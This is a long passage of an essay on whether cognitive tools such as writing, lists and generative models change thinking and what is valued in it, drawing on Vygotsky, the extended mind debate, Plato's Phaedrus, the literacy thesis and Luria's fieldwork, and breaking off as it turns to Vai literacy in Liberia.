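# Do the Tools We Think With Change What Thought Is and What Is Valuable in It? From Writing to Generative Models

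## What is being asked, and the ideas needed to ask it

A cognitive tool is an artifact or a system of signs that people use to remember, reason, calculate or compose. Examples include writing, numerals, maps, the abacus, the pocket calculator and the search engine. The newest are generative models, AI systems that produce text, images, code or proofs on request. Psychologists, anthropologists and philosophers have studied cognitive tools for about a century, often under the name "cognitive artifacts", and still disagree about how deeply these tools influence thought.

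The worry that tools harm the mind is much older than the research on it. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, from the fourth century BC, Socrates tells of a king who warns that writing will weaken memory, and critics have since said similar things about calculators and chatbots. Enthusiasts have made equally large claims about the benefits of such tools. In a 1968 essay, later printed by the Laboratory of Comparative Human Cognition (1992), the psychologist Sylvia Scribner expected inventions such as number systems and writing to transform culture as well as the mind, though she conceded that no experiment yet supported the idea directly.

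Part of the trouble is that the two camps are often arguing about different things. The debate involves at least three claims, and a person can hold any one of them without the others.

### Three claims about a shopping list

The **skill claim** is that using a tool for thinking, such as a shopping list, changes which mental abilities people have. After years of writing lists, a shopper may hold fewer items in mind than before, or may have become better at planning a week of meals. In his encyclopedia entry *Cognitive Artifacts*, the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins writes that abilities people often use when working with a tool tend to develop, while those the tool displaces may atrophy.

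The **nature claim** is stronger and has two versions. In the first, the tool becomes part of what human thinking is, so the list is part of the shopper's memory, even though it is on paper. In the second, the tool makes a new kind of thinking possible. With the items on paper, the shopper can group them, compare them with last week's and notice what is missing, and some scholars trace whole forms of reasoning to operations like these. Someone can accept the skill claim and still reject both versions, since a weaker memory is the same sort of memory as a strong one.

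The **value claim** is that a tool changes which kinds of thinking are worth having. The argument is that once paper is cheap, memorizing thirty items is no longer worth the practice it takes. In *The Power of Representation*, the American cognitive scientist Don Norman takes this view of stage performers who memorize the names of everyone in a room or give the cube root of a serial number. He calls these "unessential skills" because the rest of us live productive lives using paper, calculators and printed calendars instead.

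Whether a skill is valuable, in the sense of being worth having, is a separate question from whether people value it. Audiences pay to watch memory feats and applaud the successful ones, so people evidently value the skill, but it may or may not be worth having. A historian can use wages, prizes, exam syllabuses and applause to trace how what a society rewards changed after a new tool arrived. This evidence cannot establish that the society was right, because societies can prize the wrong things. Norman describes one way this can happen. People tend to lose sight of whatever they cannot represent in their tools, and then give it little weight, however much it matters.

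Evidence still bears on the value claim, because many judgements of worth rest on a factual premise. Suppose a teacher defends mental arithmetic by saying that it helps pupils notice absurd answers on a calculator. An experiment can test that claim, but it cannot test the claim that mental arithmetic is a good thing for a person to be able to do, whatever its effects. Arguments about schooling usually mix the two defences, and they become heated largely because people answer one with evidence relevant only to the other.

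### How a sign rearranges a task

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky argued in *The problem of the cultural development of the child* (1929) that a memory aid does not work by giving a person more of the memory they already had. The evidence came from experiments with children in Moscow. The experimenters gave a child more words or figures than the child could remember unaided, and put some irrelevant objects (paper, pins, string and small shot) on the table. The child could solve the problem by turning the objects into signs, by tying knots in the string, tearing the paper or counting off the shot.

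Vygotsky used a triangle to show how a sign changes memorizing. In ordinary memorizing, the child links a stimulus A directly to a response B. With a sign X, the child links A to X and X to B, reaching the same result indirectly. The sign changes the structure of the operation, which now draws on comparison, reasoning and the recall of old connections, but it adds no new mental ingredient, because each link is still an ordinary association. Vygotsky compared this to the way a new tool reorganizes manual work.

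In *The Memory of Primitive Man*, Vygotsky retells a story from Herodotus in which the Persian king Darius leaves a group of Ionians to guard a bridge over the Danube. Darius ties sixty knots in a strap and tells them to undo one each day. When the knots run out, they may go home. With the strap, the men don't have to rely on memory alone because they have set up a reminder, and Vygotsky saw in this the step from using memory to controlling it. The essay's ranking of whole peoples as more or less "primitive" has aged badly, but the point about knots does not depend on it.

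Norman makes a related point about lists. In one of his examples, two people take turns picking digits from 1 to 9, no digit can be picked twice, and the first to hold three digits that add up to 15 wins. If player A has 8, 4 and 5, and B has 2 and 3, most people have to work to find B's best move. Arranging the digits in a square makes it easier, with 4, 3, 8 in the top row, 9, 5, 1 in the middle and 2, 7, 6 at the bottom. Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other three digits do, so the game is noughts and crosses. A holds two corners and the center, and B can see at a glance that they must take the 6. The problem is the same, but writing it down differently lets the player solve it by looking instead of by doing arithmetic.

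The same thing happens with less playful lists. Norman reports a case from the psychologist Ruth Day, in which an 81-year-old stroke patient went home with a neat list of six drugs, each with its dose and frequency. The list suited the doctor, who thinks drug by drug, but the patient had to read and interpret all six lines to find out what to take at lunchtime. Day rearranged the same information as a grid, with drugs down the side and times of day across the top, and people in her experiments read the grid more accurately. So a list does change the task a person performs, and a badly chosen list can change it for the worse.

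For Norman this means that a tool looks different to an observer than to its user. An observer who watches the person and the tool together sees improved memory, while the user sees a new task of writing the list, remembering to bring it, reading it and interpreting the entries. Hutchins argues that someone who writes a thing down and reads it later is using different skills to do a job that memory used to do, and has not amplified their memory.

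### What stays when the tool is gone

If a shopping list does part of the job, it matters whether we measure the shopper with it or without it. In *Partners in Cognition* (1991), a paper about computers, the educational researchers Salomon, Perkins and Globerson gave this distinction the names that most later work uses. Effects *with* a technology are what people achieve while working in partnership with it. Effects *of* a technology are what carries over when they work without it, which the researchers called a "cognitive residue". They argued that both depend on whether the person engages thoughtfully with the tool, so the same computer could have a large lasting effect on one student and little on another.

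Vygotsky's experiments show what a residue can look like. When the experimenters gave children picture cards to help them remember words, the younger ones at first used the cards without understanding how they helped. They said whatever word a card suggested, which was often not the word they had heard. Then they learned to choose a card that fitted the word. After some practice with the same cards in a fixed order, many had learned the cards themselves and no longer needed to look at them. Vygotsky called this "ingrowing" and gave the example of children who count on their fingers and later count in their heads. He offered the sequence as a hypothetical scheme, and the paper gives no figures for how many children followed it. He also held that for many functions the external sign is the final stage (Vygotsky (1978), *Internalization of Higher Psychological Functions*). The shopping list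 is an example, since we don't expect shoppers to stop needing it.

Handing mental work to something outside the head, so as to spend less effort on it, is usually called cognitive offloading. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) discusses an example from the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into slots. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that turning a shape through 90 degrees in the imagination takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while turning it on the screen takes about 100, plus 200 to select the button. Players press the button partly to find out whether a shape will fit, so they are using the screen to think.

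Whether offloading is a loss depends on where the saved effort goes. In *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI*, an account of a research workshop in Yokohama, Tankelevitch, Kittur and colleagues (2025) ask when what others call "laziness" is better described as moving effort to another task. Researchers can't tell whether people are being lazy or moving their effort elsewhere from an experiment that tests only the offloaded skill.

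Testing people "without the tool" is also less simple than it sounds, because other aids may remain. Hutchins cites research on supermarket shoppers who follow a regular route, so that seeing the shelves reminds them what to buy. Without a list, they would still have those reminders. Such a test also involves a choice about what counts as ability. In *Mind in Society*, Vygotsky imagines two ten-year-olds who both solve problems at the level of an eight-year-old when working alone. With some guidance from an adult, one reaches the level of a twelve-year-old and the other that of a nine-year-old. The examiners of the time counted only the unaided score, and so called the children equal. The help in this case came from a person, but deciding whether to allow calculators in an examination involves the same sort of choice.

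### Otto's notebook

Salomon and colleagues treated it as an open question whether intelligence belongs to the person or to the person and machine together. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that if some part of the world does a job that we would call thinking "were it done in the head", then it is part of the thinking. This is the extended mind thesis. Its best-known defence is a story about two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York.

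Inga hears about an exhibition, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down whatever he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the museum's address in it and goes to 53rd Street too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, because the belief was stored in her memory. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for Inga. They add a twin of Otto, identical from the skin inward, whose notebook has 51st Street by mistake, so he goes there instead. On their view, the two men have different beliefs, although the only present difference between them is in their notebooks.

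The obvious differences between Otto and Inga are hard to use against the argument. Someone could steal Otto's notebook, but Inga could also lose access to her memories by getting drunk or suffering a brain injury. Otto has to look at a page, but how a memory feels when it comes to mind does not seem to determine whether it is a belief. Clark and Chalmers limit the thesis by listing four features of the notebook: Otto consults it constantly, he can get at the information easily, he trusts it automatically, and he endorsed each entry when he wrote it. They are unsure whether the last is essential. A weekly shopping list fits these criteria poorly, since its owner uses it for an hour and throws it away. In 1998 they thought the Internet would probably fail too, except for someone unusually reliant on computers and unusually trusting of them. Clark has since applied the thesis to generative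 AI.

Menary (2010), in *The Extended Mind*, collected the early debate, including the reply critics repeat most often, by the philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa. They accept that Otto depends on his notebook but deny that anything follows about where his mind is. They argue that something can be coupled to a mind without being part of it. The metal strip in a thermostat bends with the temperature of the room, yet nobody concludes that the bending happens in the air. Adams and Aizawa also ask for a mark that distinguishes mental processes from others. Human memory has characteristic patterns, such as better recall for the first and last items in a series, and a notebook has none of them.

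Clark replies that coupling is not meant to make the paper itself think, just as a single brain cell does not think but is part of a system that does. This answers the thermostat example fairly well. It leaves open why the system should include the notebook but not the pen, the desk or the electric light, and the four features are the only criteria Clark and Chalmers offer for drawing that boundary.

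The philosopher Kim Sterelny takes a middle position, that tools scaffold minds by supporting and shaping them from outside. He compares this to cooking, which does part of the work of digestion. Human teeth and guts have evolved to rely on cooking, but little is gained by counting a saucepan as part of the digestive system. Sterelny also doubts that people should trust a notebook as they trust their own memory, because others can tamper with it. His view keeps most of what is interesting in the extended mind, including the idea, which Clark and Chalmers also stress, that brains develop around the tools they grow up with, but it drops the claim that those tools can be part of the mind.

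### What would have to be observed

The skill claim is the easiest to test. The test compares people who have used a tool with similar people who have not, or the same people before and after using it. Everyone should be tested without the tool, preferably some time later. Similar people are hard to find, because people who can read have usually also been to school, and people who take up a new technology early are often richer or younger than those who do not. A gain that appears only while the tool is in use is an effect with the tool, and doesn't show whether the person's own abilities have changed.

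Greater speed or accuracy would not be enough to establish the "new kind of thinking" version of the nature claim. Users of the tool would have to reason in a way that comparable non-users cannot, even with more time and effort. Ideally, some trace of the steps, like the children's choice of cards, would also show that the operation has a different structure. The "part of the mind" version is harder to test. Observers can establish whether someone consults a device constantly and trusts it without checking, and if the person does not, the claim fails for them. But Adams and Aizawa can accept every such observation and still deny that the device is part of the mind. Perkins (1993), one of the three who named "effects with" and "effects of", accepts that a person and their surroundings can be described as a single thinking system, and suggests asking whether that description yields insights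 we would otherwise miss.

Observation alone cannot establish the value claim. Records can show that rewards moved from one kind of thinking to another, and experiments can test the factual premises people use to defend that change. But the claim also requires an argument about which abilities are good for people to have, and for which people.

The same questions therefore apply to each case, from the Greek alphabet to mathematical proofs by AI. Did the tool change an ability, a kind of thinking, or only what people could do while using it? Whom did it change, given that a tool may reach scribes, pupils or professionals long before anyone else? What is the evidence, and could schooling or wealth explain it instead? And when people began to prize a different kind of thinking, who set the new standard?

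## Writing in ancient Greece

The Greeks adapted their alphabet from a Phoenician script, probably in the eighth century BC, after about four hundred years without writing. By the time Plato was born, around 427 BC, Athens had schools that taught reading, laws on public display and a small trade in books. Plato made the most famous argument that a cognitive tool damages the people who use it. Since the 1960s, several scholars have argued nearly the reverse, that writing gave the Greeks logic, history and philosophy.

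### The king's objections

Near the end of the *Phaedrus*, Socrates and Phaedrus ask when it is proper to write things down, and Socrates answers with a story. The Egyptian god Theuth has invented numbers, geometry, astronomy, dice and, most important of all, letters. He shows his inventions to the king, Thamus, and promises that letters will make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memories. The king replies that the ability to invent an art is different from the ability to judge whether it will help or harm its users. He says that Theuth's fondness for letters has led him to claim the opposite of their real effect.

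The king complains that people who learn to write will stop practising their memory, because they will trust marks outside themselves. In the Perseus Digital Library's translation, he tells Theuth that he has invented "an elixir not of memory, but of reminding". This is a claim about skill, and the proposed mechanism is disuse. If he is right, a reader without the scroll will remember less than someone who never had one. Plato gives no evidence for this. When Phaedrus teases Socrates for making up Egyptian stories, Socrates answers that people in simpler times would listen to an oak or a rock, provided it told the truth.

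The king also says that writing gives pupils the appearance of wisdom. He predicts that they will read a great deal without a teacher and seem to know many things, but be ignorant and tiresome company. This objection would hold even if writing did not weaken memory, since a reader with perfect recall can repeat what they do not understand. When people could learn only from other people, talking like an expert was a fair sign of having studied with one, but books let readers learn to talk that way on their own.

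After the story, Socrates adds two criticisms of his own. The first is that writing is like painting. Painted figures look alive but cannot answer questions, and a text likewise only repeats the same words when a reader asks what they mean. If someone attacks it unfairly, it needs its "father", the author, to defend it. The second is that a text cannot choose its readers, so it reaches both those who understand it and those who have no business with it.

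That last complaint looks odd today, but it follows from the theory of speaking Socrates sets out earlier in the dialogue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Rhetoric and Poetry*, by the philosopher Charles Griswold, explains that a good speaker must know the different types of soul and which kind of speech works on each, and must recognize which type is listening. A scroll can do none of this, so the complaints about questions and readers are about the limits of a text as a teacher, not harm to the mind. A good teacher sitting beside the reader would deal with both complaints, and with the false appearance of wisdom, but would not help the reader's memory.

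Socrates contrasts the written word with the word "written with intelligence in the mind of the learner", which can defend itself and knows to whom it should speak. He compares the two to ways of sowing. A sensible farmer may plant a "garden of Adonis", a festival pot of seeds that come up in eight days, but only for fun. He sows the seeds he cares about in proper ground and waits eight months for them. Similarly, someone who knows about justice will write for amusement and to store up reminders for a forgetful old age, but will do the serious planting in conversation, where a student's understanding can grow and pass to others.

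Socrates accepts writing as a reminder for people who already know the subject. His ranking of conversation above writing is a value claim. It rests partly on the factual charges against writing and partly on the view that understanding is worth having only if the person who has it can explain and defend it. A reader could reject the king's prediction about memory and still accept that view.

### Why Plato wrote it down

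Socrates wrote no books, but Plato, who put these words in his mouth, wrote dozens of dialogues. Scholars disagree on whether the criticism applies to those dialogues fully, partly or not at all. Griswold points out that earlier in the conversation Socrates finds nothing shameful in writing itself, only in writing badly. Griswold also sees the dialogue form as some sort of response to the criticism. No character called Plato ever speaks, so readers must weigh the arguments themselves without the author's verdict. This addresses the criticism only partly at best, since a written dialogue still cannot answer a new question.

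In *The Consequences of Literacy* (1963), the anthropologist Jack Goody and the literary historian Ian Watt described Plato as torn between oral and literate culture. They noted that Socrates attacks writing through a myth, the typical form of an oral culture, while most of the dialogues dissect the recorded opinions of other philosophers, which Goody and Watt considered a literate practice. In *Orality and Literacy* (1982), the literary scholar Walter Ong, a former student of the print theorist Marshall McLuhan, remarked that Plato had to write down his objections to make them effective, and that only a mind already shaped by writing could have produced such an analysis. Ong's first remark is fair, but his second assumes that writing creates analytical thought, which is the claim in dispute.

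In *Dissemination*, the French philosopher Jacques Derrida concentrated on the word *pharmakon*, which Theuth uses for his letters and the king repeats in his reply. In Greek it can mean a medicine, a poison or a magic potion. Translators have to choose one word, and have tried "elixir", "recipe", "potion" and "remedy". Derrida objects that "remedy" makes Theuth look like a simpleton or a swindler whom the king then corrects, whereas the Greek word already contains both the promise and the warning. He also cites the *Timaeus*, where Plato distrusts even effective medicines and advises using them only for the most dangerous diseases, because they disturb the natural course of an illness and may make it worse. On this reading, writing is a drug of that sort, which comes from outside and interferes with living memory.

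Derrida argues that Plato tries to control the ambiguity of *pharmakon* by sorting things into opposites, such as inside and outside, living and dead, truth and appearance, and that the attempt fails. The best support for this is that Socrates, when he describes the kind of speech that is superior to writing, calls it a word *written* in the mind. The point about *pharmakon* is sound, and it corrects people who quote the king as though Plato were simply against writing. Derrida blamed that idea on a "blind or grossly insensitive reading", a phrase that Tampoia takes as a starting point in *Bi-medial Plato, Derrida's pharmakon*. Derrida also suggests that the difference between inside and outside itself arises from something like writing. That is a theory about the whole of Western philosophy, and the double meaning of one Greek noun is a thin basis for it.

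Derrida also points out that the king who judges writing does not write himself, because he has servants to take dictation, and that letters have no value in the story until he has pronounced on them. The people the king describes, full of borrowed learning, resemble the sophists, travelling teachers who charged fees and competed with philosophers for pupils. One of them, Hippias, was especially proud of his memory techniques. The charge that books produce people who only seem wise was therefore also part of a dispute about whose teaching deserved respect.

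### From reciting to asking what it means

The literacy thesis is the view that writing brought about logic, abstraction, history and science. It is a nature claim of the second sort, because on this view writing made new kinds of thinking possible. Its main supporters proposed several mechanisms, and the evidence for each is different.

The classicist Eric Havelock built on the work of Milman Parry, who had shown in the 1920s and 1930s that the Homeric poems consist largely of stock phrases that singers use to compose aloud. Havelock asked how keeping customs, laws and history in poems like these would affect a people. Material that has to survive in memory needs rhythm and vivid characters doing things. Listeners learn it by identifying with Achilles or Odysseus and repeating the lines, which leaves little room for examining them. *I.A. Richards on Eric Havelock*, on the website McLuhan's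 New Sciences, reprints a passage in which Havelock imagines a listener interrupting a recital with "What do you mean? Say that again". An answer would have to use different words, and those words would no longer be poetry. Once the material is written down, people can interrupt without risking its loss.

Havelock, in *Preface to Plato* (1963), reasoned that a revolution of this sort should have left marks on the vocabulary and grammar of Greek, and he set out to trace the growth of abstract words before Plato. In *The Alphabetic Mind*, he takes the opening of the *Iliad* as an example. The poet asks a goddess to sing of an anger that brings countless sufferings on the Greeks and hurls the souls of heroes down to Hades. Everything in the sentence is doing something to somebody. A modern summary might be "The subject of the poem is the anger of Achilles, and its consequences were disastrous."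 This gives much the same information, but the agents and their actions have become "subject" and "consequences", joined by forms of the verb "to be". Havelock thought that critics who found abstract ideas in Homer were reading the second kind of sentence into the first. When Plato's Socrates asks what justice is, he wants an answer of the second kind, not a story about a just man.

Greek prose of Plato's time contains more abstract nouns than Homer's poems do, but this compares philosophy with heroic poetry. Nobody recorded how Homer's contemporaries argued over a boundary or a debt, so part of the change Havelock measured may be a change in what the Greeks chose to write down.

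### Seven sons, then five

Goody and Watt started from societies that anthropologists could visit. The Gonja of northern Ghana explained their state through the story of its founder, Jakpa, whose sons had each ruled a division of the kingdom. When the details were first recorded, around 1900, Jakpa had seven sons, one for each of the seven divisions whose chiefs could take the throne in turn. At about that time two of the divisions disappeared, one as a punishment for supporting an invader and the other through a British boundary change. Sixty years later, people telling the story gave Jakpa five sons and did not mention the founders of the two lost divisions.

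British officials in Nigeria wrote down the long genealogies that the Tiv cited in court. Forty years later, officials were still consulting these lists, and the Tiv told them that the lists were wrong. Neither side saw that the genealogies had to change to keep describing how living groups were related. Goody and Watt called this process homeostatic, by analogy with how a body keeps itself in a steady state. People remember what still matters and forget the rest, so the past they remember always agrees with the present. Since there is no old version to compare, no one notices a contradiction.

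Writing preserves old versions of stories. Within a century or two of Homer being written down, Greek authors were complaining that the stories did not fit together. Hecataeus, at the end of the sixth century, called the tales of the Greeks numerous and ridiculous and offered his own account. Xenophanes objected to gods who behaved disgracefully. A century later Thucydides left out of his history whatever he could not check, relying on his own notes and on eyewitnesses. Goody and Watt argued that the sense of the past as different from the present grew out of comparisons like these. They accepted that a sceptic in an oral society might be as sharp as Hecataeus, but that sceptic's doubts would be lost when the sceptic died, whereas a Greek could write them down for later sceptics to build on.

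Goody and Watt argued that the Greek alphabet was easy enough for most citizens to master, and so took control of knowledge away from priests and officials. A scribe needed at least six hundred signs even for the simplified cuneiform of Assyria, and a reader of Chinese needed at least three thousand. The Greek alphabet had a couple of dozen letters, and Plato allowed three years for learning them.

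Goody and Watt also saw a link between letters and logic. The Greek word for an element was the same as the word for a letter of the alphabet. Plato compared reasoning to combining letters into syllables, and Aristotle used letters to stand for the terms of an argument. In a modern version, if all A are B and all B are C, then all A are C, whatever A, B and C may be. Written letters make it easy to show the form of an argument without its content. Goody and Watt called this "fairly convincing evidence" of a causal connection. Plato's comparison shows that he found the alphabet a useful model for thought, but it doesn't show that the alphabet taught him to think.

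Goody and Watt heavily qualified their historical case, though readers mostly remembered what they said about the alphabet. They called their generalizations tentative and credited trade, cheap papyrus and the loose political organization of the Greek cities with helping literacy to spread. They also doubted that the evidence could ever settle whether the alphabet caused the new ideas or was only a condition for them.

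### Sorting a list, and hearing a word

Goody's later book, *The Domestication of the Savage Mind* (1977), shifted focus from the alphabet to what people can do with marks on a surface. Suppose a temple steward hears reports of forty deliveries in a day, such as barley from one farm and oil from another. With a good memory, he can say who brought the oil. Ranking all forty by size is much harder, because he has to hold them in mind while he compares them. If they are written on a tablet, he can copy them out by size, then by farm, then by type of goods, producing three arrangements that nobody ever spoke aloud. Sorting by type also raises a question that people can ignore in conversation. Vinegar comes from wine but goes on food like oil, so the steward has to decide which column to put it in.

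Goody studied the administrative lists of Sumer and Egypt, in which simple sequences later gave way to groupings under more abstract categories. He also applied his argument to anthropology, his own field. He held that its tables contrasting "primitive" and "modern" thought had exaggerated how fixed and opposed the categories were. The medievalist Jean-Claude Schmitt recalls that Goody's remarks on lists led him directly to study how alphabetical order emerged in thirteenth-century works for preachers.

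This is the best-supported mechanism in the literacy thesis, since anyone can test it with forty items and a pencil. But it gives less support to claims about the alphabet, because the Sumerians and Egyptians wrote without one in the Greek sense. A steward who could not write could also sort the jars themselves, or pebbles that stood for jars, much as the Ionians at the Danube counted days with knots. The gain comes from lasting signs that a person can move around, and writing is one very flexible way to make them.

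Ong made the strongest claim, in a chapter called "Writing Restructures Consciousness". He began with the fact that sound vanishes. By the time a speaker reaches the end of the word "permanence", the beginning has gone. Someone who solves a difficult problem in a society without writing can keep the solution only by putting it in a memorable form, such as a proverb or a rhythmic formula, and so thinks in those forms from the start. A writer can put a thought down and return later to remove the inconsistencies. Writers also work alone and address people who are absent, and Ong believed that this separates thinkers from what they think about. He held that after enough writing, literate people think this way even while talking.

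Ong doubted that a literate person could think of the word "nevertheless" for a whole minute without some image of its spelling. Most readers who try will probably agree with him. But the example is about how readers imagine words, and it doesn't show that writing changes how they reason. Unlike the sorting of lists, Ong's claim is about effects *of* the tool, which remain when there is no page in sight. To support it, he needed to compare readers and non-readers with otherwise similar lives, but in much of his evidence the readers had also been to school.

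### Poets, witnesses and lawsuits

The British anthropologist Ruth Finnegan, who had collected stories among the Limba of Sierra Leone, did not recognize the oral mind that these theories described. Limba storytellers reshaped old plots to make a point, and their listeners judged how well they did it. In *Oral Poetry* (1977) she discussed Somali poets who spent hours or days composing a poem in private, and reciters who then learned it closely. Havelock and Ong had described oral poetry as assembled from formulas during the performance. If poets can plan, revise and polish without writing, then reflection does not require it. Finnegan's cases do not address the point about comparing records sixty years apart, but they are strong evidence against the idea that speech confines people to formulas and the concrete.

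Another problem for the literacy thesis is that the Greeks took to writing slowly. Rosalind Thomas's *Oral Tradition and Written Record in Classical Athens* (1989) showed how long the Athenians went on trusting memory and living witnesses. They had no central archive until the end of the fifth century, after most of the changes that the thesis tries to explain. Witnesses in court gave their evidence aloud until some time in the fourth century. Thomas found that Athenian families knew little about ancestors more than a few generations back, and that they adjusted what they did know, as the Tiv had done. So a society could have an alphabet for three centuries and still remember its past in the way Goody and Watt thought typical of people without one.

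Goody and Watt cited ostracism, the vote by which Athenians banished a politician, as a sign of a literate citizen body, because at least 6,000 people had to scratch a name on a piece of pottery. A find from 1937 makes that evidence look weaker. In a single well near the Acropolis, archaeologists found about 190 pieces bearing the name of Themistocles, and only fourteen people had written them. Someone had evidently prepared them in advance to hand out to voters. Some of those voters may have been able to write the name themselves, but they did not need to write in order to vote.

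The historian of science Geoffrey Lloyd agreed that something new had happened in Greece but gave a different reason for it. In *Magic, Reason and Experience* (1979), he traced the Greek interest in proof to the assemblies and law courts of the city-states, where ordinary citizens listened to rival speakers and then voted. Speakers there learned to produce evidence, expose contradictions in the other side's case, and ask what would settle the matter. Lloyd noticed that Greek doctors and philosophers took much of their vocabulary of evidence and testing from the courts. The medical treatise *On the Nature of Man* ridicules public debates about what human beings are made of, in which the same speaker never wins three times in a row. The audiences at these debates did not need to read to judge the arguments.

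Lloyd's account explains why people looked for contradictions, which the literacy thesis leaves open. A written record makes it possible to find a contradiction, and an opponent in a lawsuit has a strong reason to look for one. Goody and Watt had mentioned the decentralized politics of the Greek cities, but mainly as a reason why literacy spread. The two explanations can also work together, since writing allowed many speeches and treatises to survive and draw replies from strangers.

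China gives the most useful comparison, because writing flourished there in a different social setting. Goody and Watt had presented Chinese writing as the extreme case of a script so hard that only a small elite could use it. In a volume that Goody edited in 1968, the anthropologist Kathleen Gough replied with material from China and India. She showed that literacy could spread widely without an alphabet, and she denied that it always brought democracy or led people to question myth and authority. Chinese scholars also wrote critical history. Sima Qian, around 100 BC, compared his sources and said when he doubted them. The Mohists, a philosophical school some two centuries older, wrote about definition and the standards of good argument. Yet this did not grow into a tradition of formal proof like the Greek one, and Lloyd, in later comparisons, thought it mattered that Chinese thinkers more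 often had to persuade a ruler than a crowd of equals. So critical history did not require an alphabet, and a script alone does not determine how people use it.

### What Goody claimed

Goody accepted much of Gough's criticism. He wrote that he and Watt had been dealing with "necessary rather than sufficient causes", and later said that "implications" would have been a better word than "consequences". By 1977 he was describing critical thinkers he had met in societies without writing, and he concluded that the structures of myth had constrained them but not imprisoned them. His critics still considered him a technological determinist, someone who thinks a tool brings about social change by itself. The most influential critic, Brian Street, argued that literacy is always bound up with power. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology, scholars generally shifted their attention from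 writing systems to their social setting in the 1980s.

In *Rethinking the Goody Myth* (2006), the psychologist Michael Cole, who had worked with Goody in Liberia, and the anthropologist Jennifer Cole argued that Goody had rejected determinism from the beginning, and that critics could find a clear disclaimer for every passage that seemed to prove them right. They also explained how the misreading arose. Goody often wrote sentences, and sometimes whole essays, that are hard to read as anything but determinist. In the 1977 book he drew on psychologists who had found that unschooled people did worse on tests of reasoning and classification, and who at that time had no good way to allow for social setting. Some readers took such results to mean that people without writing think like children, and in 1979 the anthropologist Christopher Hallpike said so outright.

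John Halverson, in a 1992 article on what he called the implosion of the literacy thesis, raised a logical objection that the disclaimers do not answer. An argument is valid or invalid whether someone speaks it or writes it, so he saw no reason why the medium should improve anyone's logic. If Goody then conceded that society determines what people do with writing, it was hard to see what was left for writing to explain. Cole and Cole reply that one can consistently give weight to both the tool and its setting, and they are right, since an effect can depend on both. But once Goody had found critics and sceptics in villages without writing, he could no longer claim that writing was necessary for critical thought. Writing could still be necessary for criticism that accumulates, in which each generation works on the exact words of the last.

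That narrower claim is about what a society can do with its records, and it implies little about the mind of any one reader. Goody came to a similar view, complaining that psychological tests catch only the short-term effects of literacy on individuals and miss those that build up over centuries. Havelock and Ong's claims about the literate mind do concern individuals, but they cannot be tested with ancient texts. Testing them required living people who could read and write but had never been to school, and in the 1970s Cole and Sylvia Scribner found such people among the Vai of Liberia.

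## Literacy without schooling among the Vai of Liberia

Scribner and Cole had a model for their work in Liberia in the expeditions of the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria, a close colleague of Vygotsky. In 1931 and 1932, Luria led expeditions to villages and nomad camps in Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan to study how social change affected the way people reasoned. Khan (2014), in *On One Expedition for the Study of Cognitive Processes*, notes that these expeditions came long before the well-known Western studies of culture and thought. Luria recorded remarkable conversations with people who could not read, but the conversations could not show what reading itself does to the mind.

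### Why keep the log?

At the time, the Soviet state was merging private farms into collectives and opening village schools. Luria studied two groups that these changes had hardly reached, women in remote villages and peasants who still farmed for themselves, none of whom could read. He compared them with three groups already taking part in the changes, which were women on short courses for kindergarten teachers, activists on the collective farms, and students at a women's teacher-training school. Luria writes in *The Making of Mind* that the team avoided anything that felt like an examination. They talked with villagers in tea houses and around campfires and presented the tasks as riddles, while an assistant took notes nearby.

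In one task, the interviewers showed drawings of a hammer, a saw, a log and a hatchet and asked which were alike. People who have been to school usually leave out the log, because the others are tools. Rakmat, a thirty-year-old peasant who could not read, kept all four, because a saw and a hatchet are no use without wood. When he was told that another man had left out the log, he guessed that the man had plenty of firewood. When the drawings were of a rifle, a dagger, a bullet and a swallow, he agreed that the swallow was not a weapon but kept it in, since otherwise there would be nothing to shoot. So Rakmat could use the category but did not think it a good reason to group things. Three other villagers insisted that a log is a tool, which Luria took as a sign that words like "tool" had a more concrete meaning for them.

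Luria's team also used syllogisms, in which two statements lead to a conclusion. In one about a familiar crop, the interviewer said that cotton grows where it is hot and dry and that England is cold and damp, then asked whether cotton could grow there. Unschooled villagers often replied that they had never been to such a place. If the interviewer pressed them to go by the words alone, they reluctantly gave the expected answer. They resisted more when the subject was unfamiliar. In another syllogism, the interviewer said that all bears are white in the far north, where there is snow, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what color the bears there are. A 37-year-old villager said he had only ever seen a black bear, and that his people did not talk about what they had not seen. He would have believed an old man who had seen a white bear and told him about it, but he would not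 take the interviewer's word.

Luria concluded that these farmers reasoned well about matters they knew but had not learned to use syllogisms to reason beyond their own experience. The villager's answers could also mean that he had a clear rule about whose word to accept, and that the interviewer's premises were hearsay under that rule.

People with only a year or two of schooling sorted by category and solved the syllogisms easily, but schooling was not all that set them apart. The activists on the collective farms had taken short courses, and many could barely read, but they also planned production, divided up the work and dealt with many more people than a peasant did. The students at the teachers' school had more schooling and more practice in reading, and had also entered a new social world. Every group that had been to school had also joined the new institutions, and no group had learned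 to read outside a class. Luria credited the whole change in people's lives, especially schooling, but his comparison could not separate the causes.

According to Cole's *Foreword* (1976) to the English translation of Luria's book, Luria had also gone partly to find evidence that socialism benefited the intellect. Soviet critics nevertheless read the results as an insult to the people he had interviewed, and the book did not appear in Russian until 1974. Cole admired the interviews but doubted that the villagers who had been to classes had acquired new modes of thought. He was more inclined to believe that they had learned to apply modes they already had to the kind of question an experimenter asks. The results support the nature claim if Luria's reading is right, but only a skill claim if Cole's is.

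### A script learned from a friend

The Vai live on the northwest coast of Liberia. About 150 years before Scribner and Cole arrived, they invented a script for their own language, with some 200 characters that stand for syllables. Scribner and Cole (1978), in *Unpackaging literacy*, describe how people learned it. The learner, nearly always a man, asked a friend or relative to teach him. He memorized the characters, practised on lists of names and then on letters, and finished when he could write a letter without mistakes, usually after two weeks to two months. He had no textbooks or professional teacher, and did not have to master any new body of knowledge.

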